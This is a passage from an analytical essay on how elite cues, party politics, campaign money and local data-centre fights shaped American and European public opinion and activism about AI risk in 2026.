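Zaller's example of elite agreement is President Nixon's unexpected announcement of wage and price controls in August 1971, which commentators of all political views praised. Support among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight, while support among the whole public rose by only about 10 points, according to Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*. The most attentive people moved furthest, as his model predicts. But Nixon was also the activists' party leader, so loyalty could explain much of the jump without any general agreement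 among elites.

The Vietnam War is a better test because elites agreed at first and then divided. The Senate authorised force by 88 votes to 2 in 1964. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) reports that over the next two years, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. If liberals had been thinking the war through for themselves, the two groups would probably have moved in the same direction. Under the model, they diverged because the anti-war message was still faint and only the most attentive liberals had heard it.

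Other evidence fits the model less well. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) tested it on Canada's 1988 election, which was mostly about a free trade agreement with the United States. Among the most politically aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But among voters who knew the parties' positions, the most aware were no more likely than the others to take the view that suited their party or values. They also object that the model's predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is. Since nobody has defined these precisely, a defender of the model can adjust them after seeing the results.

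Gabriel Lenz found that voters adopt their party's position on an issue but give it little weight when they vote. Zaller has conceded this limitation: "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." This matters for mobilisation because an elite cue could persuade millions of people to tell pollsters that AI is dangerous without persuading them to do anything about it.

Politicians also adjust their messages to what they expect voters to want. President Kennedy privately thought the Vietnam War was hopeless in 1963, but believed voters would vote him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. A senator who starts warning about extinction from AI may likewise be following voters. Public concern and elite warnings could then rise together even if the warnings had no effect on the public.

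### Why a split may help campaigners

Political opportunity theory focuses more on when people protest than on what they believe. Tarrow, in *Power in Movement*, defines political opportunities as features of the political environment that encourage collective action by changing people's expectations of success or failure. They include better access to decision-makers, unstable party loyalties, influential allies and splits among elites. When elites divide, those out of power have a reason to present themselves as the people's champions, and they can bring a movement money, publicity and protection.

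Tarrow uses the Great Depression to show that grievances alone are not enough to mobilise people. Workers in Britain, Germany, France and the United States all faced mass unemployment, but strikes surged only in France and the United States, where new reforming governments were reluctant to help suppress labour.

The evidence is mixed, however. *Opportunity for Whom?* (Ramos, 2008) contrasts Doug McAdam's finding that elite divisions and available allies increased black Americans' mobilisation for civil rights with studies in which threats had the same effect. *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity* (Meyer and Minkoff, 2004) cites Meyer's earlier research on American campaigners against nuclear weapons, who won the most public support when government policy was most hostile and the normal routes to influence seemed closed. They were also least likely to achieve their aims at those times.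 If both favourable and hostile political conditions can produce protest, the theory needs to specify in advance which will do so in a given case.

The two theories make different predictions about AI.

| | Elites agree that AI is dangerous | Elites divide over the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Zaller's model | The warning gains authority, and attentive people in both parties accept it | Attentive people divide too, provided that the elites divide by party |
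| Political opportunity theory | The public stays fairly calm, because no powerful faction needs campaigners' help | Campaigners gain allies, and protest grows |

Both accounts could be right when elites are divided, since the public could become polarised and campaigners could still recruit the side that agrees with them. The accounts conflict more when elites agree, because a warning that everyone believes might lead people to protest or might convince them that the authorities are dealing with the problem.

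*Who Gets to Come In?* (Bin Afzal and Omosun, 2025), a review of research on immigration, offers some support for the calming effect of elite agreement. It cites Jin's argument that hostility to immigrants persists when political elites disagree about immigration, while the public tends towards neutrality when they agree. But immigration is a familiar issue with obvious party positions, so this pattern may not hold for AI.

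### Scientists who never agreed

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023 was the closest elites came to agreeing on existential risk before 2026. American worry about AI rose sharply that year, while protest stayed tiny. The rise in worry fits Zaller's prediction about opinion, and the lack of protest fits political opportunity theory's prediction about action. This is weak evidence for either, because people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time and campaign groups barely existed.

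Agreement among scientists was also incomplete. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called fears of an AI takeover preposterous. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. That is far from a consensus that catastrophe is likely, and equally far from one that the danger is imaginary. Some people in the industry give higher figures. Elon Musk has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10–20%, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*

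This disagreement gave voters little guidance, since neither side belonged to a party. The parties had not yet given clear cues either, so Zaller's model would predict no link between ideology and support for regulation, and Lundgren and Tallberg found none. Support also did not depend on how much people trusted technology firms.

Zaller's 1992 book included a parable in which experts work out policies and parties pass them on to voters. In 2012 Zaller rejected this account and the idea that scientists usually start partisan disputes, giving abortion as a counterexample. Feminists and religious conservatives fought their way into the coalitions that choose each party's candidates, the parties took opposite positions, and many voters changed either their opinion or their party. If AI follows the same path, agreement among scientists will matter less than whether a determined group gets a party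 to adopt its position.

### The calls to slow down and the replies

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of rival AI companies publicly agreed within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. calling on companies to pace the development of frontier models. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction of the essay at 7 p.m.

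The change was less sudden than it looked. Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development in early June, and Altman had said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Amodei's essay added the more frightening forecast that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

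The executives agreed on a general direction more than on specific policies. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman promised to do the same. Amodei also wanted common safety standards, limits on the rate of progress and international agreements. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes these as ranging from a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to a much harder "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Hassabis said the details still needed work, and nobody had settled how much to slow progress.

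Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train these models, called Coxon's warning "deeply untrue" at an investors' conference two days before the essay, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning*. Huang then told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and that the people spreading the fear must have "ulterior reasons", according to Hong (2026), *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*. Huang had been less dismissive in August, saying that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to Dina (2026), *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

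Huang and Amodei disagreed more about extinction than about what companies should do. Huang called safety concerns legitimate and said that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". But he wanted courts and regulators to apply existing law before anyone wrote new rules for AI, and accused the companies of trying to escape laws that already apply to them. He may have had competition law in mind, since rivals who agree to slow down could look like a cartel. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

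President Trump replied by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Two days after the essay, he called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. On 19 September, he announced an "AI Force" and an AI "czar" but named nobody and set no date. Huang openly sided with Trump and told him that he "saw through" the doomsaying, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*.

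China objected mainly to the essay's politics. Amodei had argued that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chinese leaders have also warned about AI, especially in foreign hands, so this reply is weak evidence of whether they think AI could cause extinction. The reply probably helped Trump's case more, because a slowdown is harder to defend if the main rival seems unwilling to join. Amodei conceded that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

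### Companies that warn about what they build

A warning from an AI company is an unusual elite cue because the speaker is also creating the danger. People usually find a speaker more believable when the message goes against the speaker's interests. Yet many listeners find a chief executive less believable for saying that the company's product might kill everyone, even though saying so seems to go against the executive's interests.

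Critics suspect that the warnings serve the companies. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules written in its own favour, such as rules too expensive for small competitors to follow. Berkowitz suggests a milder motive, that companies facing a crackdown would rather help design it. Huang has interests too. At the conference where he dismissed Coxon's warning, he defended a forecast of $3–4 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure by 2030, much of which would go to Nvidia.

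The companies can be sincere and still refuse Sacks's dare. If each of four labs would prefer that all of them slow down, but would rather race than be the only one to stop, each will call for a slowdown and keep building. A lab that was only pretending to want a slowdown would do the same. Amodei defends a version of this position, arguing that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless.

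Decisions that require sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than essays. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and that decision probably required a sacrifice. Giving outside evaluators office passes and laptops requires much less, though a company could lose a lot if the evaluators found something serious.

The companies' agreement lends authority to the claim that AI is dangerous, because the people making it know the models best, and campaigners can quote them. But it also implies that those people are now dealing with the problem. Campaigners have to counter that impression, because it could discourage the public from mobilising.

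### How the public responded

Negative views of AI in the Reuters/Ipsos polls rose by only three points between August and September. 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, so lack of awareness can't explain the small rise. This suggests that the companies' agreement did not give the warning authority, which should have increased worry much more.

Zaller's formula gives a rough estimate of how few people the warning persuaded. In August, 64% did not hold the negative view. If 69% of them heard the news, about 44% of all adults both heard it and could still change their minds. A three-point rise in the negative view means that about 3 in 44 of that group, or 7%, accepted the message. Allowing for the polls' margins of error, the figure could be from zero to about 16%. This assumes that nobody changed their mind in the other direction and that the question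 measured the relevant opinion. It may not have, because someone can come to fear extinction and still think that AI's effect on society today is good.

A small average change could also hide a split, with Democrats becoming more worried and Republicans less so. The Politico poll of 13–15 September allows a partial check because it grouped people by 2024 presidential vote. Blaze Media reported that 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant risk, the totals were 34% on the right and 43% on the left. The sides differed somewhat more over a pause, which 44% on the right and 58% on the left supported.

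So voters on both sides shared much of the fear but differed more over the remedy, roughly as Zaller's model would predict. Huang and Trump both rejected the warnings, but only Trump gave a clear party cue, and it was mostly about the slowdown. Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban superintelligence. The Republican senator Ted Cruz was also alarmed about the risk, which should have weakened the cue to Republican voters. However, the left may have favoured a pause more all along. The published figures don't show whether the gap was widest among people who follow politics closely, so the poll can't distinguish Zaller's explanation from an ordinary difference in attitudes to regulation.

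Campaigners behaved as political opportunity theory predicts. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, called the moment "the kind of chance we have dreamed of" in a post urging supporters to drop everything, according to Understanding AI. With the midterms 51 days away, some members of Congress begged the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI. They fit Tarrow's description of elites in search of a popular cause. The House left for a seven-week recess anyway, so campaigners had a better chance of winning publicity than legislation.

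It is doubtful that the split itself produced more protest. The surge in PauseAI's sign-ups probably began before Amodei's essay and certainly before Trump's "conspiracy" post. The San Francisco march in September, when the split was most public, was small, and the much larger November march was in London, far from the quarrel in Washington. The organisers' work and the publicity around Coxon explain this sequence at least as well as division among elites does.

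Trump's refusal to regulate might also have motivated people by making them feel that nobody in power would protect them, as hostile policy seems to have done for campaigners against nuclear weapons. In September, this effect can't be separated from that of gaining allies, because Trump's hostility and the companies' support came within days of each other.

### An experiment on who gives the warning

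The main experiments on public opinion about AI have varied the message or the policy but not the speaker. Lundgren and Tallberg varied who would write the rules, not who recommended them, and Hoes and Gilardi varied only the content of headlines. Neither study shows whether people would respond differently to the same warning from Amodei, Coxon or Cruz.

Bin Afzal and Omosun cite research on other issues by Martin Gilens and Naomi Murakawa, suggesting that elite cues work best when an issue is complex and people know little about it, which describes AI well. They also cite a study by David Darmofal, which found that people often disagree with experts when politicians they like challenge those experts. If this holds for AI, Trump's dismissal could cancel out a warning from scientists among his supporters, but might have no effect on people who dislike him.

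A useful experiment would randomly vary who gives a warning about AI and how political leaders respond. Everyone outside a control group would read the same warning about loss of control, attributed to an AI company's chief executive, a researcher who had resigned, or a senator from either party. Some would also read that leaders of both parties agreed, others that Trump had rejected the warning while leading Democrats backed it, and the rest would read nothing more. The researchers would measure how closely participants follow politics beforehand, then ask them about the danger and offer them a real petition to sign and a place at a local meeting.

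Zaller's model predicts that a party split over AI would push the opinions of attentive Republicans and Democrats apart and barely affect people who ignore politics. Political opportunity theory predicts that a split would lead more people to attend a meeting than agreement would, even if their opinions about the danger stayed the same. If agreement reassures people that the problem is being handled, those who read that both parties were working on it would be more worried about AI but less likely to sign a petition.

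The experiment would need about 1,800 people per group to have the standard 80% chance of detecting a rise in signatures from 10% to 13%. Comparing the three kinds of reply with a control group would take about 7,200 people. Checking the result separately for attentive and inattentive supporters of each party would take about 29,000, roughly twice as many as took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments.

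## Parties, elections and campaign money

Two months before the US midterms of November 2026, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. Many Democratic candidates campaigned against technology companies, and the party won heavily. Voters who called AI crucial to their vote backed Democratic House candidates by 66% to 31%. Fear of AI is still less partisan than most American political disputes, although these results make AI look like a Democratic issue.

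### Why parties take up an issue or avoid it

A party "owns" an issue when voters think it handles that issue better than its rivals do. The political scientist John Petrocik argued in 1996 that candidates mostly try to make an election about the issues their party owns, instead of trying to win arguments about the issues the other side owns. In the United States, for example, Republicans have traditionally owned crime and Democrats healthcare. A new issue has no owner, so a party that raises it may end up helping its opponents.

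AI may split Republican supporters, because any clear position on it would displease some people the party needs. President Trump and his advisers want faster AI development, but parts of his base distrust the companies he has sided with, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson have both talked about job losses, child safety and the industry's political power.

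A small outsider party has fewer votes to lose than a large party if it takes a strict position on AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this position would win any party 2% of the electorate from its rivals and drive away a tenth of its own supporters. A party with 40% of the vote would lose 4 points, gain 2 and finish on 38%. A party with 5% would lose half a point, gain 2 and finish on 6.5%. Sara Hobolt and Catherine de Vries call parties that promote a neglected issue "issue entrepreneurs", and their main example is small parties that campaigned against European integration.

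Bonnie Meguid found in 2005 that large parties can then ignore the small party, copy its position or attack it. Copying tends to win voters back, while attacking draws more attention to the issue and strengthens the small party's association with it. The United States has almost no small parties in Congress, so its issue entrepreneurs either work inside the big parties by standing in primaries (the votes that choose a party's candidates) or, like Bannon, hold no elected office.

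### Whether Americans are sorting by party

The clearest sign that opinion is dividing along political lines comes from a question YouGov asked twice. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would wipe out humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

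If Trump's dismissals had convinced conservatives that AI was safe, fewer of them should have been worried by 2026, though he may still have prevented a rise in concern. Liberals may have been reacting to AI executives' support for a president they dislike. Two readings three years apart cannot show when liberals changed their minds or which event caused the change.

Among politicians, the parties started further apart and then moved closer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 county, city and township officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation rose in both parties, but much faster among Republicans. Officials in the two parties expected similar effects from AI and disagreed mainly about what to do.

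The table lists these results with three others. One is from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

| People and date | Opinion | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local officials, 2022 (Hatz and colleagues) | Government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% | 32 |
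| Local officials, 2023 (Hatz and colleagues) | Government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% | 16 |
| Public, 2023 (YouGov) | Concerned that AI could end humanity | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| Public, early 2026 (GZERO Media) | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Public, August 2026 (The Conversation) | Opposed to data centres in their community | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| Public, September 2026 (YouGov) | Concerned that AI could end humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 |
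| Public, September 2026 (Blaze Media) | In favour of pausing AI | 58% | 44% | 14 |

The questions differ too much to show a trend, except where the same one was asked twice. But every gap from the late summer of 2026 is between 14 and 24 points, and in no case do majorities on the two sides want opposite things. Over half of Republicans opposed local data centres, and the share of Republican voters who favoured a pause was higher than the 31% of all Americans who wanted AI development to continue. So opinion on AI is partly divided by party, mainly because the left has become more alarmed.

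Politicians cross party lines more dramatically. In September 2026 Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington and called for federal restrictions on AI. According to Texas Public Radio, Sanders wants an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wants slower development, a national regulator and a complete cutoff of China's access to American AI technology. Both could support the same regulator, but Bannon's policy on China would probably prevent Sanders's treaty.

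Trump, his former adviser David Sacks and technology investors such as Marc Andreessen are on the other side, arguing that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Even they are not entirely consistent. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in May 2026 the administration arranged for Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to new models, less than a year after it had dropped the word "safety" from the name of the body that checks them.

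About four in ten people trusted neither party on AI in polls by AP-NORC and CNN. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that AI was the only bright spot for Republicans in a September New York Times/Siena poll, and that their lead on it was small. With so many people trusting neither party, that lead could easily disappear during a campaign.

### How Democrats used AI in the midterms

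Democrats campaigned on AI before voters saw it as their issue, by linking it to subjects on which voters already tended to believe them, such as household bills and the power of rich companies. In Texas and Ohio, where many data centres are being built, Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown used unease about the construction to help defeat Republican incumbents, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called the Republican senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

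Extinction also came up, usually in attacks on billionaires. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that technology bosses were building bunkers while warning that their own AI risked human extinction. Voters could agree with that criticism without having any opinion on how likely extinction is.

Republicans faced conflicting pressure from Trump and their constituents over data centres. Trump said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should turn data centres down, but many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted building as the election approached. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that the party's "beat China" message had not resonated where the party needed it to.

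It is hard to say how many votes any of this moved. If the 23% of voters who called AI and data centres crucial in CNN's exit poll split 66% to 31%, they contributed about 8 points to the Democrats' national margin:

0.23 × (66 − 31) ≈ 8 points

That is an upper limit on the effect AI could have had through this group. The real effect was probably far smaller, because most of these people would have voted Democratic anyway. Almost any issue that voters called crucial would also have shown a Democratic lead, because Democratic supporters gave most issues higher ratings.

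The August survey deals with this problem better. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with intending to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, so the link isn't simply due to Democrats disliking data centres. But people who are angry with Trump for some other reason might turn against the data centres he promotes. CBS News also found that most Republican voters who opposed local data centres still voted Republican.

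Republicans had plenty of other reasons to lose. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about prices and the war with Iran. Democrats finished with 260 House seats and took nine Senate seats from Republicans, according to Daily Kos' *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the party's voters as united against Trump but split over which issues matter most. In a wave that large, a candidate who never mentioned AI could also have done well.

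After the election, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to an exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power, reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The group wants Democrats to campaign on the subject, and the exit poll's question was narrower than the one asked in September. Democrats may now have an advantage on data centres but not on AI safety.

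### What the campaign money bought

Most of the money came through super PACs, campaign funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominated, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter safeguards. Its nonprofit arm raised $80 million, about half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

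Anthropic barred the use of its gifts on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The restriction matters less than it sounds, because a group that pays for its educational work with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donations on campaigns. Both networks backed Republicans and Democrats, which suggests that neither saw AI as one party's issue.

This annoyed the White House. Before the midterm campaign began in earnest, a person familiar with Trump's thinking called the industry's hiring of a Democratic strategist "a slap in the face", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. In March 2026 Trump's allies launched Innovation Council Action, which promised to spend more than $100 million on supporters of his AI policies. The group had posted and then removed web pages calling worries about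 jobs, energy use and safety "hoaxes", according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. Almost three months after the launch, Transformer found no record of election spending by the group, as it reported in *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs, in 68 congressional races (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The higher figures probably include spending outside those races, such as the $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

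Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) won. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races (59%). This comparison overstates Leading the Future's influence, because the group gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. Competitive races are better evidence of what the money could do. The table shows four of them, using figures from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

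| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First's network against the Republican, Gabe Evans | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for the Republican, Laurie Buckhout, in her primary, then $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |

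Bores had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, and about two-fifths of the two networks' combined spending on primaries went to his race. Leading the Future's side won but spent barely half as much as Bores's supporters, so money alone does not explain his defeat well. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

White thought the real aim was to frighten other candidates. She told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, but that the winning side could use the result as a warning. If that was the aim, it partly backfired, because the defeat mobilised safety advocates and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. By October, Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

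Leading the Future then mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated that by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future says the reason is that money does more in primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

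Research on campaigns supports that explanation, whatever the group's motives. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on whom Americans choose in general elections. Persuasion works better in primaries, where voters can't follow the party label. One exception in general elections was telling persuadable voters about a candidate's unusually unpopular position. An advertisement tying a candidate to data centres might therefore work better than one praising a candidate the industry likes.

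Graham lost despite $4.8 million in support, but her defeat does not show that AI money harmed her. The biggest sums arrived in the final weeks, when her seat already looked vulnerable, and may have been a response to that.

Few of the advertisements would have taught voters anything about AI. One quoted Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, and another praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). So more than $100 million could be spent on an election without making AI much more salient to voters. News coverage of the spending may have raised the issue's salience more than the advertisements did, by giving Democrats a villain.

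Leading the Future's spending may still help it in Congress, because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one and a few grateful legislators can help to do it. But some of the candidates it backed have already disappointed it. Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on AI more than they feared the industry's spending.

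### Who manufactured the alarm

Opponents of regulation say the wave of fear in September 2026 was bought. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, makes this charge against the marchers in San Francisco. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accuses Dario Amodei and Sam Altman of seeking regulatory capture to create a cartel. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls Humans First, a group that organises conservatives against AI, a front for effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, and its donors fund a large share of AI safety work. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares the outside experts who test AI models to the officials and researchers it accuses of censoring social media.

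Some of this has a factual basis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how safety advocates were trying to reach the public by sponsoring social media posts, working with influencers such as the YouTube presenter Hank Green, and running an eight-week fellowship for online creators. That was in April, five months before Coxon resigned, so the network was already in place by then.

The industry's side was organised too. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published by the newsletter Model Republic, the campaigner Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X by dozens of accounts critical of AI safety. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that safety is a cause of the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Each had been around for a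 long time, and its use spiked straight after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm, or the White House.

Johnston concludes that the charge of running a coordinated influence campaign applies to the accusers as well as the accused. His evidence shows that industry figures were prominent in the backlash, but not that they caused it. He searched for accounts that pushed this message, so his sample can't be used to estimate what share of all criticism came from the industry. Critics who had never spoken to one another would also have started posting when Coxon's thread went viral. Some of the most frequent posters had no known industry ties, and a few were on the left.

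Johnston has better evidence of coordination from earlier in the year. In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, he reports that over a dozen conservative accounts attacked a bill on AI chip exports within 27 hours of each other, using nearly identical wording. Two of them made the same typo, which is unlikely if they were writing independently. He suspects that a public relations firm paid for the posts, but it is unclear who might have hired the firm.

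Safety advocates have a separate answer to the claim that AI companies spread fear as marketing. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi points out that the companies discourage employees from talking about extinction, and that the most worried employees feel they have to resign before they can speak. This answers the marketing theory well but is weaker against the cartel theory, since a company could want both quiet employees and rules that hurt its rivals.

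Paid promotion is weak evidence about whether a fear is justified or sincerely held. Renee Spaziani, for example, helped organise a protest against a data centre in New Jersey after seeing a Facebook advertisement twice. She told a reporter for Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* that her concern was the building, and that she knew nothing about the Humans First activist who had turned up.

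The backlash may affect party loyalties more than it affects the argument about AI. A Defense Department post in September called for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "HOAX". Conservatives can learn from these statements which side is supposed to worry about AI, but nothing about what AI can do. If the gap in fear between liberals and conservatives keeps growing, this kind of labelling is a likely cause.

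### Why Britain and the EU have had less of this

British voters are at least as worried about AI as Americans, yet no large British party has made it a main theme. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, a report on a survey of 2,774 adults in December 2025, found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, while 80% distrusted the government's ability to control it. People who had stopped supporting the governing Labour Party were markedly more concerned about AI than those who had stayed. Former Labour supporters who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the Greens, and the rest to Reform UK.

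The report's claim that anxiety about AI "is reshaping the electoral map" goes further than its evidence. People who have given up on a government are often more pessimistic about many things, and AI may just be one of them. The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether voters worried about AI before they decided to leave Labour. A more useful finding is that the message that regulation would rein in billionaires' power over technology appealed to both Green and Reform voters. American Democrats won with a very similar message a year later.

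British parties had less reason to campaign on AI. The country had no general election in 2026 and need not hold one until 2029. Conservative and Labour governments have both courted AI companies while promising to make AI safe, so neither party can easily attack the other's record. Reform and the Greens could campaign as outsiders, but time spent on AI would leave less for the issues that already win them support, immigration for Reform and the environment for the Greens.

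Britain's rules on candidate selection and campaign spending also limit what outside groups can do. Parties choose their own parliamentary candidates, so there is no primary like Bores's in which an outside group can punish a politician for a bill. Parties and candidates cannot buy television advertising. At the 2024 general election, a party contesting every seat in Great Britain could spend up to about £34 million nationally, while an outside group was limited to well under £1 million. Public First spent about a third of the party limit on Bores alone.

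British campaigners have therefore approached politicians one at a time. The campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 of them backed its call for binding regulation, according to *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026). After Coxon's resignation, a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models (Fortune, 2026). Such support is easy to win because an MP can give it without the party taking a position, but ministers can easily ignore it for the same reason.

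The large parties in the European Union share responsibility for its main AI law, the AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. This left them little to fight about on AI in the elections that June. Voters also tend to treat European elections as a verdict on their national governments. Most frontier AI companies are American, so politicians on the left or the right can criticise them without attacking a large domestic industry, and the subject divides European parties less than it might.

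That could change, since the 2023 German survey already found that support for legal requirements on AI depended on which party people intended to vote for. France's presidential election in April 2027 will give candidates outside the mainstream their best chance yet to test whether European voters respond to a campaign against AI companies.

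## Local opposition to data centres

Many more Americans have taken political action against data centres than against the AI models that run in them. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40. But campaigners talked mostly about water, electricity and land, so it is unclear how much their success helps people who want frontier AI to be safe.

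### Why a building is easier to fight than a model

A developer usually needs a council or planning commission to approve a data centre, often at a public meeting on a known date. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) argues that zoning decisions and water permits give organisers an opening, because elected officials can say no. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?* points out that people can speak at a council meeting, even if they may not be able to stop Anthropic from distributing its model Claude. The harms, such as noise, higher bills and lost farmland, fall on nearby residents, who can easily picture them. In terms of the participation rule, each resident has a much better chance of affecting the outcome than someone marching for a global pause.

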